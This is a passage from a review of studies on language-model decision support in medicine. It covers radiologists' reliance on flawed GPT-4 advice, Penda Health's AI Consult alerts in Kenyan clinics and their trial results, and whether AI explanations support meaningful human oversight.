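There is little sign in the figures that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot flawed advice more often than a plain diagnosis did, although Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of wrong plain ones. They followed wrong advice much more often when given a ranked list, accepting its first suggestion in 63–80% of the cases where it was wrong. Each figure comes from only a few cases, and GPT-4 did not get the same ones wrong in every format.

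The result for the list matters for proposals such as Miller's to show doctors several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. But their list also ranked the diagnoses and labelled one as the best fit, whereas Miller's aid wouldn't recommend any. A fair test of Miller's idea would leave out the ranking.

Few of these trials provide much evidence on time, and evidence on workload is even scarcer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 50 physicians, found that those who could use a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those with conventional resources. That difference could be due to chance. Their reasoning was not significantly better either, although the model working alone scored 16 points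 higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

In all of these trials the patients were cases on a screen, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model in everyday care. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year course and treat almost any complaint. The tool, AI Consult, sends the electronic record to GPT-4o at set points as the clinician fills it in, such as when the clinician has entered a diagnosis. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green needs no response, yellow is optional reading, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

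Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how they arrived at this design in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When red alerts were too frequent, clinicians began to ignore them. If an alert came after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, it was awkward to change those steps.

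Korom and colleagues, most of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had the tool. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The clinicians may have learned from the alerts, or learned to write notes that don't trigger them.

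Notes are an imperfect measure of such a tool because it prompts clinicians to write better ones. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues therefore measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, slightly in the tool's favour, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and no benefit.

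Expert reviewers again rated clinicians' notes as better when they had the tool. Yet the trial found no difference between the groups in how well clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts did not noticeably slow clinicians down. No serious adverse event was related to the tool.

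The reviewers also examined 1,000 outputs with red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in 28.4%. Clinicians relied on the advice too little even though every alert came with a reason, whereas most laboratory studies report that people rely on advice too much.

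This may be partly because accepting advice takes one click in an experiment, while in a clinic it can mean another test, a longer history or a different conversation with a patient who is ready to leave. An explanation doesn't remove that work. AI Consult also interrupts clinicians after they have made a decision, so they already have a view to defend. Neither Kenyan study had a comparison group that received alerts without reasons, so neither can show what the reasons contributed.

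### Explanations and the duty of human oversight

Wright notes that regulators want AI systems to explain themselves, and that companies treat explanations as a safeguard against blind reliance. Jain and colleagues set a more demanding standard, arguing that effective human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers, requires complementarity. Without it, they argue, there is little reason to keep a person in the process.

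In these medical studies, explanations have not produced complementarity, where people and the model together are more accurate than either alone. CORA alone was more accurate than the physicians who used it, and Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity, but by sending doubtful cases to people, who saw either quotes or nothing.

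Their standard may be too strict a test of oversight. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average can still be valuable if they stop its most dangerous mistakes. Physicians kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, so they were far from deferring blindly, but that count doesn't show which errors got through or how much harm they would have done. A hospital could find out by planting known errors of different severity in the advice, as the researchers in Pakistan did. With real patients, it would need a second person to catch every planted error the reviewer missed.
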